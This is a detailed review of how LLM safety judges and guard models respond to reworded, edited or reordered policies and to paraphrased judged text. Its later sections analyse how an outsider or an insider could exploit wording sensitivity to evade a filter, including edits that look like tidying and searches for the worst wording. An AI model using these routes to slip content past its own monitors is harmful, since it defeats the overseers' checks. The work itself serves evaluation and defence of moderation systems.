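They don't put numbers on the prior, but invented numbers show how the account works. Suppose a judge starts with odds of 99 to 1 that neutral information about self-harm is safe, and reading variant B multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 20. The odds in favour of "safe" are now 99 to 20, so the judge still favours "safe", with a probability of 83%. If it had started with even odds, the same rule would have made it favour "unsafe", with a probability of 95%. In the margin account, training gives the text a wide margin, and the new rule shifts the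 score too little to cross the threshold.

This fits the finding that the base definition was superfluous. That definition resembles the policies that model developers use, so it mostly repeats the standard a judge would apply without it. The ball-sports rule is a harder test of the account. For this rule, Alloula and colleagues had several models write 240 replies: 100 about ball sports, 40 about other sports, and 100 about unrelated topics such as photosynthesis. Most judges classified more than 95% of the replies correctly. They also broadly followed two altered versions of the rule, one that forbade only non-ball sports and one that forbade all sports.

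The ball-sports rule conflicts with how the judges already classify texts, although Alloula and colleagues regard it as unrelated to anything a judge has learned about safety and therefore not opposed by any prior. Under the ordinary safety policy, the judges scored 58% on the 240 texts, which is the score for calling every text safe, since 140 don't concern ball sports. To follow the new rule, a judge had to reverse a confident "safe" on the other 100 texts, all harmless, and most judges did so easily.

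They also applied the ball-sports rule, which permits everything except ball games, to the multilingual prompts. None of these mentions a sport, so the correct verdict is "safe" for all 779, including the 310 that are unsafe under the base definition. If strong priors explain why judges resist changed definitions, resistance should be greatest here, because priors should be firmest about severe content. But most judges called all the prompts safe. A prior too weak to resist this rule is unlikely to explain why judges resist a modest change to the definition.

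A narrower version of the account would still fit the results. The ball-sports rule is short and does not resemble an ordinary safety policy, while variants A and B change a few phrases in an otherwise familiar definition. The familiar wording may lead a judge to apply its usual standard despite the altered phrases. The variants are also harder to apply, because the judge must identify the category and, for most categories under variant A, the severity. One could separate these explanations by testing judges on a one-line rule about a familiar hazard, such as "Only sexual content is unsafe", and on a long definition with categories and severity levels for harmless topics. If strong priors are the obstacle, judges should apply the long definition correctly but fail to apply the one-line rule.

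The best evidence that judges rely on priors comes from those that failed the ball-sports tests. The Claude models and Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of the multilingual prompts wrong under that rule, although they weren't among the judges that did notably badly on the sports texts. They could apply the rule to harmless texts but would not always call a dangerous request safe. Tiny Aya is small, so limited ability could also be part of the reason. Operators may not mind if a judge whose policy mentions only football disobeys it by flagging a request for child abuse material.

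Llama Guard and Nemotron did much worse than the others on the sports texts. A firm prior about dangerous content can't explain that, because those texts contain none. The explanation would have to be an equally firm prior that ordinary content is safe, or a tendency to disregard categories unlike those in their training. Nemotron did respond to other changes in its prompt. When Alloula and colleagues added background information about a text, relevant or not, Nemotron's verdicts changed more than any other judge's.

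### Classes 1 and 2

If the word "unsafe" makes judges rely on their prior, removing it should make them easier to steer. Alloula and colleagues rewrote the task as sorting requests into categories 1 and 2, with the same five topics and no mention of safety. Performance hardly changed under the base definition, but steerability on the multilingual prompts more than doubled under the altered definitions.

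That figure counts changed verdicts, whether or not the changes were right. Balanced accuracy, in percent, gives a less favourable picture:

| Texts | Variant A, safe/unsafe | Variant A, classes 1/2 | Variant B, safe/unsafe | Variant B, classes 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, prompts | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Multilingual, with replies | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| English, prompts | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
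| English, with replies | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Sorry-Bench, with replies | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

Sorry-Bench had its own two altered definitions, variants A and B. Under variant A, the numbered classes helped in every case, but by more than 3 points only on the multilingual prompts. Under variant B, they helped clearly in two cases, made little difference in two, and reduced accuracy from 68.4% to chance in one. An operator who adopted numbered classes because of the doubled flip rate could end up with a worse filter.

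The comparison also changed more than the labels. The safety version describes low and high severity within each topic and defines high severity as unsafe. The numbered version lists which content in each topic belongs in category 1 and which in category 2, then ends with an explicit rule for combining the topics. Those instructions are easier to apply whatever the labels are, so part of the gain may come from the layout. Testing the numbered version's layout with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would show how much.

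Numbers may not be neutral labels either. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* found that reversing the numbers on a rating scale changed the ratings. The effect was larger for the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 than for the 27-billion version on four of five benchmarks. Alloula and colleagues always gave the number 1 to content that a safety policy would forbid. Swapping 1 and 2 on half of the runs would show whether judges are biased toward one of the numbers.

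### Changing one rule in a list

Alloula and colleagues changed the whole definition of "unsafe", but operators more often edit a single rule. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes one such case. A software agent asked to keep public analytics data for 90 days, which the policy allowed until an edit cut the limit to 30. The guard model gives two outputs, one on safety and one on compliance with the policy. After the edit, the safety output correctly changed from "safe" to "unsafe", but the compliance output still classified the request as compliant. In another case, the compliance output was right, but the safety output was "unsafe" both before and after the edit. Whether this guard seems to follow its policy can therefore depend on which output the operator reads.

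Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested single rules on a larger scale. They took texts that violate a policy and deleted the rule or rules that each text violates, keeping the others, so that the correct verdict changes from "unsafe" to "safe". Inan and colleagues had used the same method to build training examples for Llama Guard, but *LPG* uses it as a test. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to take written policies as input, did so in 36%.

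Deleting the whole policy, by contrast, made all three models call nearly everything safe, and their F1 scores fell from 26.9%, 55.1% and 56.6% to less than 6%. So DynaGuard-8B needs a list of rules before it flags much, but its verdicts often don't depend on which rules are on the list. The judges in the study by Alloula and colleagues did no worse without their definition, probably because it described harms they would have flagged anyway, whereas rules written for one application are harder to guess.

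The 64% for Qwen3-4B may overstate its performance. Its F1 with the full policy was less than half of DynaGuard-8B's, which suggests that it missed many violations. If the count includes texts that a model already called safe under the full policy, a model that seldom flags anything will score well even if deleting the rule changes none of its verdicts. The fairest figure would cover only texts that the model flagged under the full policy. Deleting a rule also shortens the list and moves the later rules up, so the experiment needs a control that deletes a rule the text doesn't violate, to show how often those changes alone alter a verdict.

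Position does matter, as Li and colleagues found when they put the same rules in a different order. Reordering leaves the requirements unchanged unless a policy gives priority to earlier rules, so verdicts should stay the same:

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Texts with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.13% |
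| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.66% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.73% |

DynaGuard-8B had the highest accuracy in the original order and lost 7.4 points when the rules were reordered. Its verdicts varied on only about 13% of the texts, so most of the changes must have been for the worse. It may have learned where violated rules tend to appear in a list. GuardReasoner-3B gained 6.4 points and Qwen3-4B with reasoning gained 0.4, but GuardReasoner-3B was the least consistent of the four, and its verdicts varied on a third of the texts. A rise in accuracy after reordering doesn't show that a model is stable, because the original order may just have suited it badly.

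Li and colleagues also report standard deviations of 31 to 47 points for the consistency figures, but these add no information to the figures. Each text counts as either consistent (1) or inconsistent (0), so the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of consistent texts. For DynaGuard-8B that is √(0.867 × 0.133), or 0.34, the reported value, and the other three follow from the same formula. The standard deviations therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that many verdicts flip arbitrarily. The shares also include noise from rerunning the classifiers.

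Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that training on written policies eroded DynaGuard-8B's ability to reason about them. Showing this would require comparing DynaGuard-8B with the model it was trained from. The general-purpose models in these tests have half as many parameters, so none of them is that model. Li and colleagues also use the two probes to motivate their own rival guard model, which does most of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of written words. DynaGuard-8B's low result has some independent support from a benchmark in which guard models must name the rules a conversation breaks.

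### Naming every violated rule

The *SafePyramid* benchmark (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot with three policies of increasing difficulty.

At level 0, a policy has about 16 rules, each of which a judge can apply separately. About half of them concern the topic of the conversation but don't apply to anything in it. Level 1 policies average 29 rules and add exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can turn permitted behaviour into a violation. Level 2 policies have about 33 rules with the same structure, but express them through invented concepts that the policy defines. A judge can't rely on an ordinary notion of harm because the rules don't use one.

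The judge has to return the numbers of all the violated rules, typically five to seven of them. Zhang and colleagues report several scores, and the strictest accepts an answer only if the set is exactly right. The shares of exactly correct sets, in percent, were:

| Model and method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
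| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest main score of ten general-purpose models. That score tolerates a few errors, and Claude Opus 4.7 had more exact matches on levels 0 and 2.

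Exact matching makes the models look worse at reading rules than they are. If a judge has a 96% chance of getting each rule right and its errors are independent, it gets all of 16 rules right only 52% of the time, and all of 33 rules right 26% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also publish a measure of disagreement, the number of wrongly added or missed rules divided by the number of rules that appear in either the answer or the key. This measure implies that GPT-5.5 erred on 3% to 4% of rules on levels 0 and 1, and on 6% to 9% on level 2. Its exact-match score therefore fell from 54.0% on level 0 to 35.3% on level 1 more because the list was longer than because each rule was harder. Level 2 does have harder rules, with about twice as many errors per rule.

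The larger gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model, had a more serious drop, from 38.6% to 2.0%, when the policy gained exceptions and conditions. When Zhang and colleagues gave it one rule at a time, with the related exceptions and conditions already picked out, it reached 42.3%. So it could apply most of the rules but couldn't work out from the full policy which ones affected each other. GPT-5.5 also did better with this help on level 1, but slightly worse on the other two levels.

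The mistakes also show that a judge can respond to a rule's words and miss its meaning. On level 0, GPT-5.5 sometimes counted a forbidden claim against the chatbot when the chatbot had only attributed it to someone else or denied it. On level 1, a common error was to apply an exception because a phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, even though the context ruled the exception out. If exceptions draw a judge's attention whether or not they apply, this error may be related to the flips that Weng and colleagues saw when they moved an exception to the front of a rule.

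Differences in style may account for some of the gap between levels, because a different model wrote the policies for each one. Three models voted on the correct answers, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the results more than 90% of the time. With 33 rules, a 2% error rate in the labels would leave only about half of the answer keys entirely correct, lowering even a perfect judge's score. Zhang and colleagues have no human baseline, so nobody knows how often a trained moderator would name exactly the right set.

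### How indifference passes for robustness

Alloula and colleagues had a model reword their judges' instructions in three ways without changing the meaning or the category definitions. Most judges' accuracy stayed the same. They took this as a sign that their judges are robust to style, and therefore that the effects of changing the definition are real. But most of the same judges were about as accurate with no definition. If removing the definition doesn't reduce accuracy, rewording the text around it is unlikely to, so the stable accuracy doesn't show whether the judges follow their instructions closely or only loosely.

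Ordinary scores such as F1 can also hide a model's failure to respond to a change in its rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with images that each appear under several policies calling for opposite verdicts. If half of the cases are violations, a model that flags everything has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7. On one half of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an accuracy of 50.0% and an F1 of 65.9, higher than GPT-5.4's F1 of 57.8. But on a paired score that gives credit only for handling the change of policy on the same image, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 2.0 and GPT-5.4 got 42.7. Song and colleagues designed the paired score alongside their own guard model, which does well on it, but flagging everything would produce the same misleading F1 regardless.

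Agreement with people also doesn't prove that a judge used the rules. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that a judge can agree with a human evaluator even where the written criteria conflict and don't settle which answer is better, so the judge must have supplied a priority that the criteria lack. A judge's stated reasons are doubtful evidence too. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited how moderation systems treat slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. They found that adding explicit definitions changed the justifications more than the decisions, so a moderator who read only the justifications would overestimate the definitions' effect on decisions.

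Weng and colleagues' Policy Invariance Score includes their strict-to-lenient control but doesn't close this gap. It checks whether verdicts change in the right direction, but not how many change. Suppose a judge never flips under an equivalent rewording, and changes only one verdict out of 200, from "unsafe" to "safe", when the lenient policy replaces the strict one. Every deduction is zero, so the judge gets a perfect score of 1 even though switching policies barely affected its verdicts. Measuring the share of required changes that a judge makes would reveal this problem, but it requires correct verdicts for every text under both policies.

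## Whether an adversary can exploit sensitivity to wording

A filter that changes its verdict when someone rewords a rule is unreliable, but not necessarily easy to evade. Weng and colleagues describe their rewritings as the ordinary variation that arises when different teams write the same policy, and they distinguish their work from studies that look for the worst possible input. Nobody chose those wordings to get a particular text past a judge. Whether an adversary could exploit wording in this way depends first on who writes the rule.

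### Who controls which words

An outsider, such as a user of a public chatbot, can't use a filter's sensitivity to its rule's wording to change a verdict, because in f(x, r) the outsider chooses only the judged text x, not the rule r. Suppose a filter catches a harmful message under the operator's wording but would miss it under an equivalent one. The message is still caught, because the filter uses the operator's wording. The sensitivity does affect which messages the filter gets wrong. If the operator had chosen the other wording, this message would have got through, but the filter might have caught some messages that it now misses.

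A filter's sensitivity to rule wording may be indirectly connected to its vulnerability to adversaries. According to the margin account, a text close to the threshold can flip after a small change to either the rule or the text. A filter with many such texts would be sensitive to both kinds of change, and an outsider could exploit its sensitivity to changes in the text. But a model could also be sensitive to one kind of change and not the other. Weng and colleagues leave a joint test of the two for future work.

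A customer or colleague who is allowed to write rules can usually write one that permits what they want, without resorting to subtle wording. Sensitivity to wording becomes useful to them when the rule has to meet someone else's standard. Suppose a company requires every department to enforce the same ban on sharing client data, but lets each department phrase its own rule. A manager could try several sentences that all appear to state the ban, and keep the one that makes the filter miss their own messages. A well-meaning colleague could get the same result by rewording a rule until complaints about false alarms stop.

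A vendor that chooses the policy wording for a safety test of its own agent has a similar opportunity. Weng and colleagues found that rewriting the policy changed the pass/fail verdict on 2.9% to 7.4% of records, depending on the judge, which they consider enough to affect a close comparison. Some of those verdicts would probably have changed on a rerun with the same wording. But they didn't select the wordings to favour anyone, and a vendor that picked the most flattering of several could gain more.

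An adversary who can edit a shared policy has the most to gain, because one edit affects every text the filter judges under it. This could be an employee with editing rights or a supplier of ready-made policies. Deleting a rule would weaken the filter more, but a colleague reading the new version would notice. If the filter is sensitive to wording, the adversary might instead weaken it with an edit that looks like tidying. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the rubrics that language models use when acting as judges, reports that subtle edits that left benchmark scores intact lowered accuracy in another domain by up to 27.9%.

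That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show the effect of a typical edit. The survey describes the edits as natural-looking and faithful to the original criteria, which is less strict than the unanimous certification Weng and colleagues required. The figure still shows why an unchanged benchmark score is poor evidence that an edit was harmless, and why a review of policy edits should include test cases from the domains where the policy will apply.

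The editor would also need to know which way a change pushes the verdicts, which is sometimes predictable. Three of the four small judges tested by Weng and colleagues leaned significantly towards "safe" under reversed framing, although reversing the framing doesn't count as an equivalent rewording. An edit that works on one judge may fail on another, since different judges rarely changed their verdicts on the same records.

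### Rewording the judged text

The relevant question for an outsider is how much a verdict depends on the wording of the text being judged. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, studied this by rewording the responses that guard models judge while keeping the models' instructions fixed. They tested a smaller and a larger version of each of three guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each model gives the probability that a response is safe, and the verdict is "safe" if that probability is at least 0.5.

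The prompts came from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for detecting implicit hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, generated the responses and rephrased each one with instructions to keep its meaning and tone. The same model then filtered out any paraphrase it classified as having a different meaning.

Pinneri and Louizos tested this filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They report a precision of over 90%, meaning that over 90% of the pairs it accepted were similar. But the filter reached that precision only when it was limited to pairs with at least 98% confidence, and it then accepted just 24 pairs, 22 of them correctly. With no confidence requirement, its precision was 64%. A human rating of 4 out of 5, which allows for minor differences in meaning, was enough for a pair to count as similar.

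The 64% probably understates how well the filter did on real paraphrases. Only about a quarter of the test pairs were similar, but most of a model's paraphrases should be similar to the original. If 80% of the paraphrases kept the original meaning and the filter's error rates were the same as in the test, about 96% of the paraphrases it accepted would be accurate. But failed paraphrases are harder to spot than unrelated sentences, so the true figure could be lower.

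Some of the published examples differ in meaning. Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. Only the second sentence allows people with permission to enter, so a different verdict could be correct. In another example, a guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. Both are harmless refusals, so the second verdict is wrong. But the second sentence implies that the conversation is unsafe, which may have lowered its score.

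Pinneri and Louizos count an original response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different verdict. The next table gives the percentage of originals that flipped, grouped by the guard model's verdict on the original, before and after the training they propose:

| Guard model | Original "unsafe", before | Original "unsafe", after | Original "safe", before | Original "safe", after |
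|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.49 | 36.78 | 1.29 | 2.90 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.09 | 50.00 | 0.54 | 1.59 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.44 | 46.84 | 4.28 | 3.63 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.66 | 65.35 | 1.48 | 2.33 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.64 | 33.80 | 0.84 | 3.56 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.38 | 35.71 | 1.09 | 1.78 |

Before training, between 59% and 80% of the originals that a model classified as unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it classified as safe. An adversary would want this change from unsafe to safe, but the high rates don't mean that most harmful responses can evade a guard model by being reworded.

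One reason is that "unsafe" here is the guard model's own verdict, not a human label. Some of these originals may have been harmless, so a flip to "safe" would have corrected a mistake. If a model calls few responses unsafe, a fair share of them may be ordinary responses that happened to score low, and their paraphrases will tend to score higher. The samples also seem small, since all six percentages in the first column match fractions with a denominator below 60, such as 13 out of 22 for the larger Llama Guard. With 22 responses, the standard error is about 10 percentage points.

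The rates also can't be compared with those of Weng and colleagues, who compared one reworded policy at a time with the original. Adding paraphrases can increase the number of originals with at least one flip but can't reduce it.

The reworded texts in this experiment are the main model's responses, which an outsider can influence only through the prompt. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of how an output guard handles ordinary variation than of whether someone can evade an input guard. Pinneri and Louizos say their approach addresses natural variation and not adversarial attacks, although they suggest it would also help when users reword messages to get around a filter.

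### Training a guard model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos propose a training method that needs no human labels. The guard model scores all the paraphrases of a response, and the method picks one target score for the whole set. Training then moves each paraphrase's score towards the target by reducing the average of |pᵢ − p̂| over the set, where pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i and p̂ is the target. Training changes only a small number of added parameters.

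Choosing the training target is difficult. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.51, so training towards it would teach the model to call all five safe. In the experiments, training towards the mean greatly reduced flips, but partly by pushing scores upwards. The model called more things safe, and its accuracy fell.

Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target based on how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, as in this example, the target is the 25th percentile, here 0.25. If a few score much lower, the target is the 75th percentile. If the spread is roughly symmetrical, the target is the 40th percentile, which leans slightly towards "unsafe".

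This rule protects against a few paraphrases that look safer than they are. It doesn't protect against the opposite case, in which the model misses the harm in most versions of a response and catches it in one or two. The target is then high, and training teaches the model to miss the harm in those one or two as well. The method rewards agreement within a set, and without labels there is no way to check whether the majority was right.

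Pinneri and Louizos report that training reduced the average flip rate by about 58%, from 36.1% to 14.9%. They averaged over three groups of originals, sorted by score (confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe), and weighted the groups equally whatever their size. The averages hide an increase, shown in the table above, in the flip rate among originals that the model classified as safe, which rose after training in five of the six models. These increases are small in percentage points, but they could outweigh the improvement elsewhere if most originals are safe.

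The figures for the smallest Llama Guard suggest that this happened. Its flip rates among "unsafe" originals match 31 out of 39 before training and 32 out of 87 after. If those are the actual counts, the number of flipped originals in this group hardly changed, and the rate fell because the trained model called more than twice as many originals unsafe. Flips also became more common among the "safe" originals, so the total number of flipped responses probably rose. Flagging more responses may still make a guard model better, but the improvement would be more in caution than in consistency.

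Accuracy improved slightly on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels. It rose in five of the six models and fell by 0.13 percentage points in the smaller Granite Guardian. Pinneri and Louizos report an average gain of about 2.5%, which is relative to the starting accuracy and equals 1.6 percentage points. Both ShieldGemma models still classified fewer than half of the responses correctly.

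Training with the mean or median as the target lowered accuracy by an average of about 1% in relative terms, so the choice of target affects whether training for consistency lowers accuracy.

Training also affected calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match the share of cases it gets right. Calibration error fell by more than a quarter in both Llama Guard models and by about a tenth in both ShieldGemma models. It rose in both Granite Guardian models, which had been the best calibrated before training. These results give mixed support to Pinneri and Louizos's claim that consistency and calibration improve together.

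They also claim the reverse, that correcting a model's probabilities makes it more consistent. The correction they tested, temperature scaling, divides every score's log-odds by the same number T. With T = 5, a safety score of 0.02 becomes 0.31. The response moves from the "confidently unsafe" group to the "ambiguous" group, but the verdict is still "unsafe", because dividing the log-odds by a positive number can't move a score across 0.5. In the larger ShieldGemma, scaling cut the flip rate in the ambiguous group from 50% to about 3%, but only by moving responses between groups, without changing any verdicts. Pinneri and Louizos prove this in an appendix and confirm that the flip rates on either side of 0.5 stay the same, so an operator who keeps that threshold shouldn't expect temperature scaling to prevent any flips.

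Pinneri and Louizos tested the trained models on four unusual styles absent from the training data, to see whether the models had only learned to handle familiar paraphrases. The training carried over to these styles only in part. Among confidently unsafe originals, the flip rate fell in all six models. Among confidently safe originals, it fell in three models and rose in the other three, including the larger Granite Guardian, where it went from 18.9% to 26.9%.

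### Average and worst case

An average flip rate measures how often the verdict changes when someone rewords a rule or a text without aiming for a particular verdict. An adversary who can try several wordings can succeed more often, because only one has to work. Suppose each of ten wordings has a 5% chance of flipping the verdict on a text, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so an adversary who can try all ten would flip the verdict about 40% of the time.

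In practice, the effects of different wordings are not independent, so the average flip rate doesn't determine how often at least one wording will work. If each of ten wordings flips 5% of texts, the share flipped by at least one can be anywhere from 5%, when all ten flip the same texts, to 50%, when each flips different ones.

The margin account predicts a figure towards the lower end, because the same borderline texts should flip under many wordings. Suppose 10% of texts each have an even chance of flipping under any given wording, and the rest never flip. The average flip rate is again 5%, but at least one of ten wordings flips the verdict for just under 10% of texts. Wordings may also share a feature, such as a stricter-sounding verb, that pushes a model the same way each time. In the record about republished health information that Weng and colleagues describe, DeepSeek flipped under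 two of the three equivalent rewordings. If flips were independent and each had a 5% chance, this would happen less than 1% of the time, although one record selected as an illustration is weak evidence.

Better evidence comes from chat models' answers to reworded requests, though these involve no guard model. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) scored Llama-2-70B-chat on up to eleven wordings of each request and recorded the lowest score. The lowest score averaged 29.2 with one wording, 21.0 with two, 15.4 with four and 9.4 with eleven, so about 70% of the fall had occurred by the fourth wording. The fall was much smaller than it would have been if the score were the share of requests answered well and the wordings were independent. In that case, the score would have dropped to 8.5 with two wordings and almost to zero with eleven.

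An adversary also has to find the worst wording. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that, for Llama-2-13b-chat, the best answer to a set of equivalent requests could score twice as high as the worst, but that the worst wording is difficult to identify. An adversary therefore won't automatically find a wording as bad as the worst one a researcher has tested, but could also find a worse one that the researcher never tried.

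When Pinneri and Louizos tested six untrained guard models, ordinary paraphrases flipped the verdict on fewer than 1% of confidently safe originals in every model, while the four unusual styles flipped between 6% and 49%. These flips are false alarms, so they wouldn't help anyone evade a filter, but an experimenter who tried only ordinary paraphrases would have badly underestimated how unstable the models could be.

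A sentence's average score can also hide extreme results on individual prompts. Pinneri and Louizos wrote a set of refusals by hand and had the larger Llama Guard score them as responses to many different prompts. One standard refusal had an average safety score of 0.999, and the more casual "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" averaged 0.976. Yet their scores differed by 0.99 on at least one prompt.

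Paraphrase tests can also underestimate or overestimate what an adversary can achieve. Researchers try to keep the meaning fixed, while an adversary can change it as long as the text still serves their purpose, so the adversary's task is easier than the tests suggest. It is harder in other ways, because a text that gets past an input guard must still get a useful answer from the main model, and an output guard may then catch that answer. The operator may also limit the number of attempts or suspend the account.

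Performance on hostile inputs needs to be tested separately. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that nine guard models were between 6.5 and 57.2 percentage points less accurate on 145 newly written prompts than on prompts from public collections. Part of the drop is due to the mix of prompts, because nearly all the new ones called for a refusal, while the public collections included hundreds of harmless prompts, which the models generally classified more accurately.

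### Direct tests of evasion through rule wording

A rule-writer could plausibly use sensitivity to wording to let chosen harmful texts through, though this is an inference from the verdict flips that Weng and colleagues measured. Someone who can try several wordings on a text can see which ones change the verdict. But a wording that works on one text may not work on the next, and a rule-writer usually needs a rule that will work on texts not yet written.

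In a direct test, people would try to get a certain kind of harmful text past the filter by choosing among rule wordings that independent readers had certified as equivalent. The test would then count how many new texts of that kind got through under the chosen wording, the original wording and a randomly picked one. Weng and colleagues didn't run such a test, nor did Yuzbashyan and colleagues or the other researchers who varied labels and templates in NLI classifiers. The edited rubrics in the survey by Chen and colleagues come closest, because the edits were designed to have an effect. But they changed which of several answers a judge preferred, and a loss of accuracy in that task can't be converted into a number of harmful messages that a safety filter would let through.

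## What moderation practice and developers' documents show

Companies that run or supply moderation systems often revise their policies, so they are well placed to see how rewording affects those systems. Some test on messages from real users, which few academic experiments do. But companies choose which results to publish, and outsiders usually can't check them.

### Playlist requests on a music platform

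The most detailed account is *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, all then at Spotify. With moderators from a large music platform, they built a collection of 2,115 requests in which users described a playlist they wanted. Each request has one of sixteen labels, and the main results cover six of them: not violating, harm, self-harm, hate, sexual content, and jailbreak (an attempt to get around an AI system's restrictions).

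GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read a description of every category and had to answer with one category name. Palla and colleagues rewrote the descriptions in five styles and averaged the accuracy of each style over five runs:

| Style | What changed |
|---|---|
| Punctuated | Altered punctuation, such as misplaced commas |
| Structured | Bullet points and sections |
| Concise | Shorter phrasing |
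| Verbose | Longer and more elaborate phrasing |
| Annotator-friendly | Plain language suited to human labellers |

The structured style had the highest accuracy and the verbose style the lowest. The punctuated and concise styles scored 78.90% and 78.97%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.631).

Palla and colleagues describe the differences in meaning as minimal, but some of them could affect a verdict. The original hate policy covers requests that "incite violence or hatred", while the verbose version extends to those that "have the potential to incite or provoke" either one. A request for songs mocking a rival country might have that potential without inciting anything. If the moderators' labels follow the original policy, a model that correctly applied the broader wording would lose accuracy. The experiment did not include human certification like that used by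 Weng and colleagues for their controlled rewordings.

A second comparison keeps the meaning fixed more reliably. Palla and colleagues supplied the policy as plain text and in XML, YAML and JSON, three formats that organise text with tags, indentation or brackets. The format can change without changing a word of any rule, but accuracy differed between formats. They chart the differences but don't discuss their size, so this is better evidence that format affects accuracy than of how much it does.

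They also tested policies written at different levels of detail. The shortest version of the hate policy is one sentence, and the fullest adds examples such as slurs, dehumanising statements and praise for hate groups. Average accuracy rose with more detail, although some categories benefited more than others. The additions settle cases that a one-line rule leaves open, so verdicts should change. Together with the poor result for the verbose style, this suggests that a longer policy helps a model only when it adds information.

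The requests came from real users, but Palla and colleagues chose the filter's model, prompts and policies for research and warn that these don't represent production systems.

### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Palla and colleagues relate their results to predictive multiplicity, a term from research on trained classifiers. It means that several models, or one model under several prompts, have similar overall accuracy but give different answers on particular cases.

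Suppose a filter judges ten playlist requests under two wordings of its policy, A and B:

| Request | Correct verdict | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block | Allow | Block |
| 2 | Allow | Block | Allow |
| 3 | Block | Block | Allow |
| 4 | Allow | Allow | Block |
| 5 and 6 | Block | Block | Block |
| 7 to 10 | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The filter judges eight of the ten requests correctly under each wording, an accuracy of 80%. It blocks four requests each time, with one false alarm and one miss. But the verdicts differ on requests 1 to 4, which is 40% of the total. An operator who replaced A with B and checked only accuracy or the number of blocked requests would not notice these changes.

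Palla and colleagues' evidence for multiplicity is that the punctuated and concise styles had similar overall accuracy but different accuracy in individual categories. Some verdicts must therefore have changed, but we can't tell how many from these accuracies, because changes within a category can also cancel out. For example, if requests 1 and 3 above were both hateful, the filter would catch the same share of hateful requests under A and B. Since both styles were about 79% accurate, their labels could have differed on anywhere from almost none of the requests to 42% of them.

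Some of the differences may also be random variation between runs. Palla and colleagues ran each style five times, but they don't report how often two runs with the same style disagreed on a request. A changed label also doesn't always matter to the user, because the platform may block a request whether it is labeled "harm" or "hate".

In further tests, larger models were less sensitive to style, which fits the low excess flip rate that Weng and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. The most capable models were still about five points more accurate on hate with the annotator-friendly style than with the structured one, though their average accuracy was nearly the same with both. The annotator-friendly version replaces "other characteristics associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization" with "other similar traits", so a change in meaning could explain some of the gap.

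### Vendors' advice on wording

In the *ShieldGemma model card*, Google warns that the model is "highly sensitive to the specific user-provided description of safety principles". Google repeats the warning for ShieldGemma 2, a later model that classifies images. The warning is fairly credible because a vendor has little reason to exaggerate its product's weaknesses. However, neither card includes a measurement, and Google doesn't specify whether the model is sensitive to what a principle requires or just to its phrasing.

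The first card also varies in its wording. Its sample prompt defines hate speech in one sentence, while its list of recommended guidelines has a longer definition that also covers age and veteran status. The guideline on dangerous content forbids "content that harming oneself and/or others". An operator would naturally correct the grammar, and Google does not say whether that would affect the verdicts.

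OpenAI gives much more specific advice in its user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard. It recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can give reasonable results with about 10,000. It also recommends headings, concise definitions of key terms, and four to six short examples close to the line between allowed and forbidden content. According to the guide, the policy should state which rule takes priority in a conflict and repeat the output instructions near the top and bottom. OpenAI advises operators to avoid the words "generally" and "usually" and to send ambiguous cases to a person.

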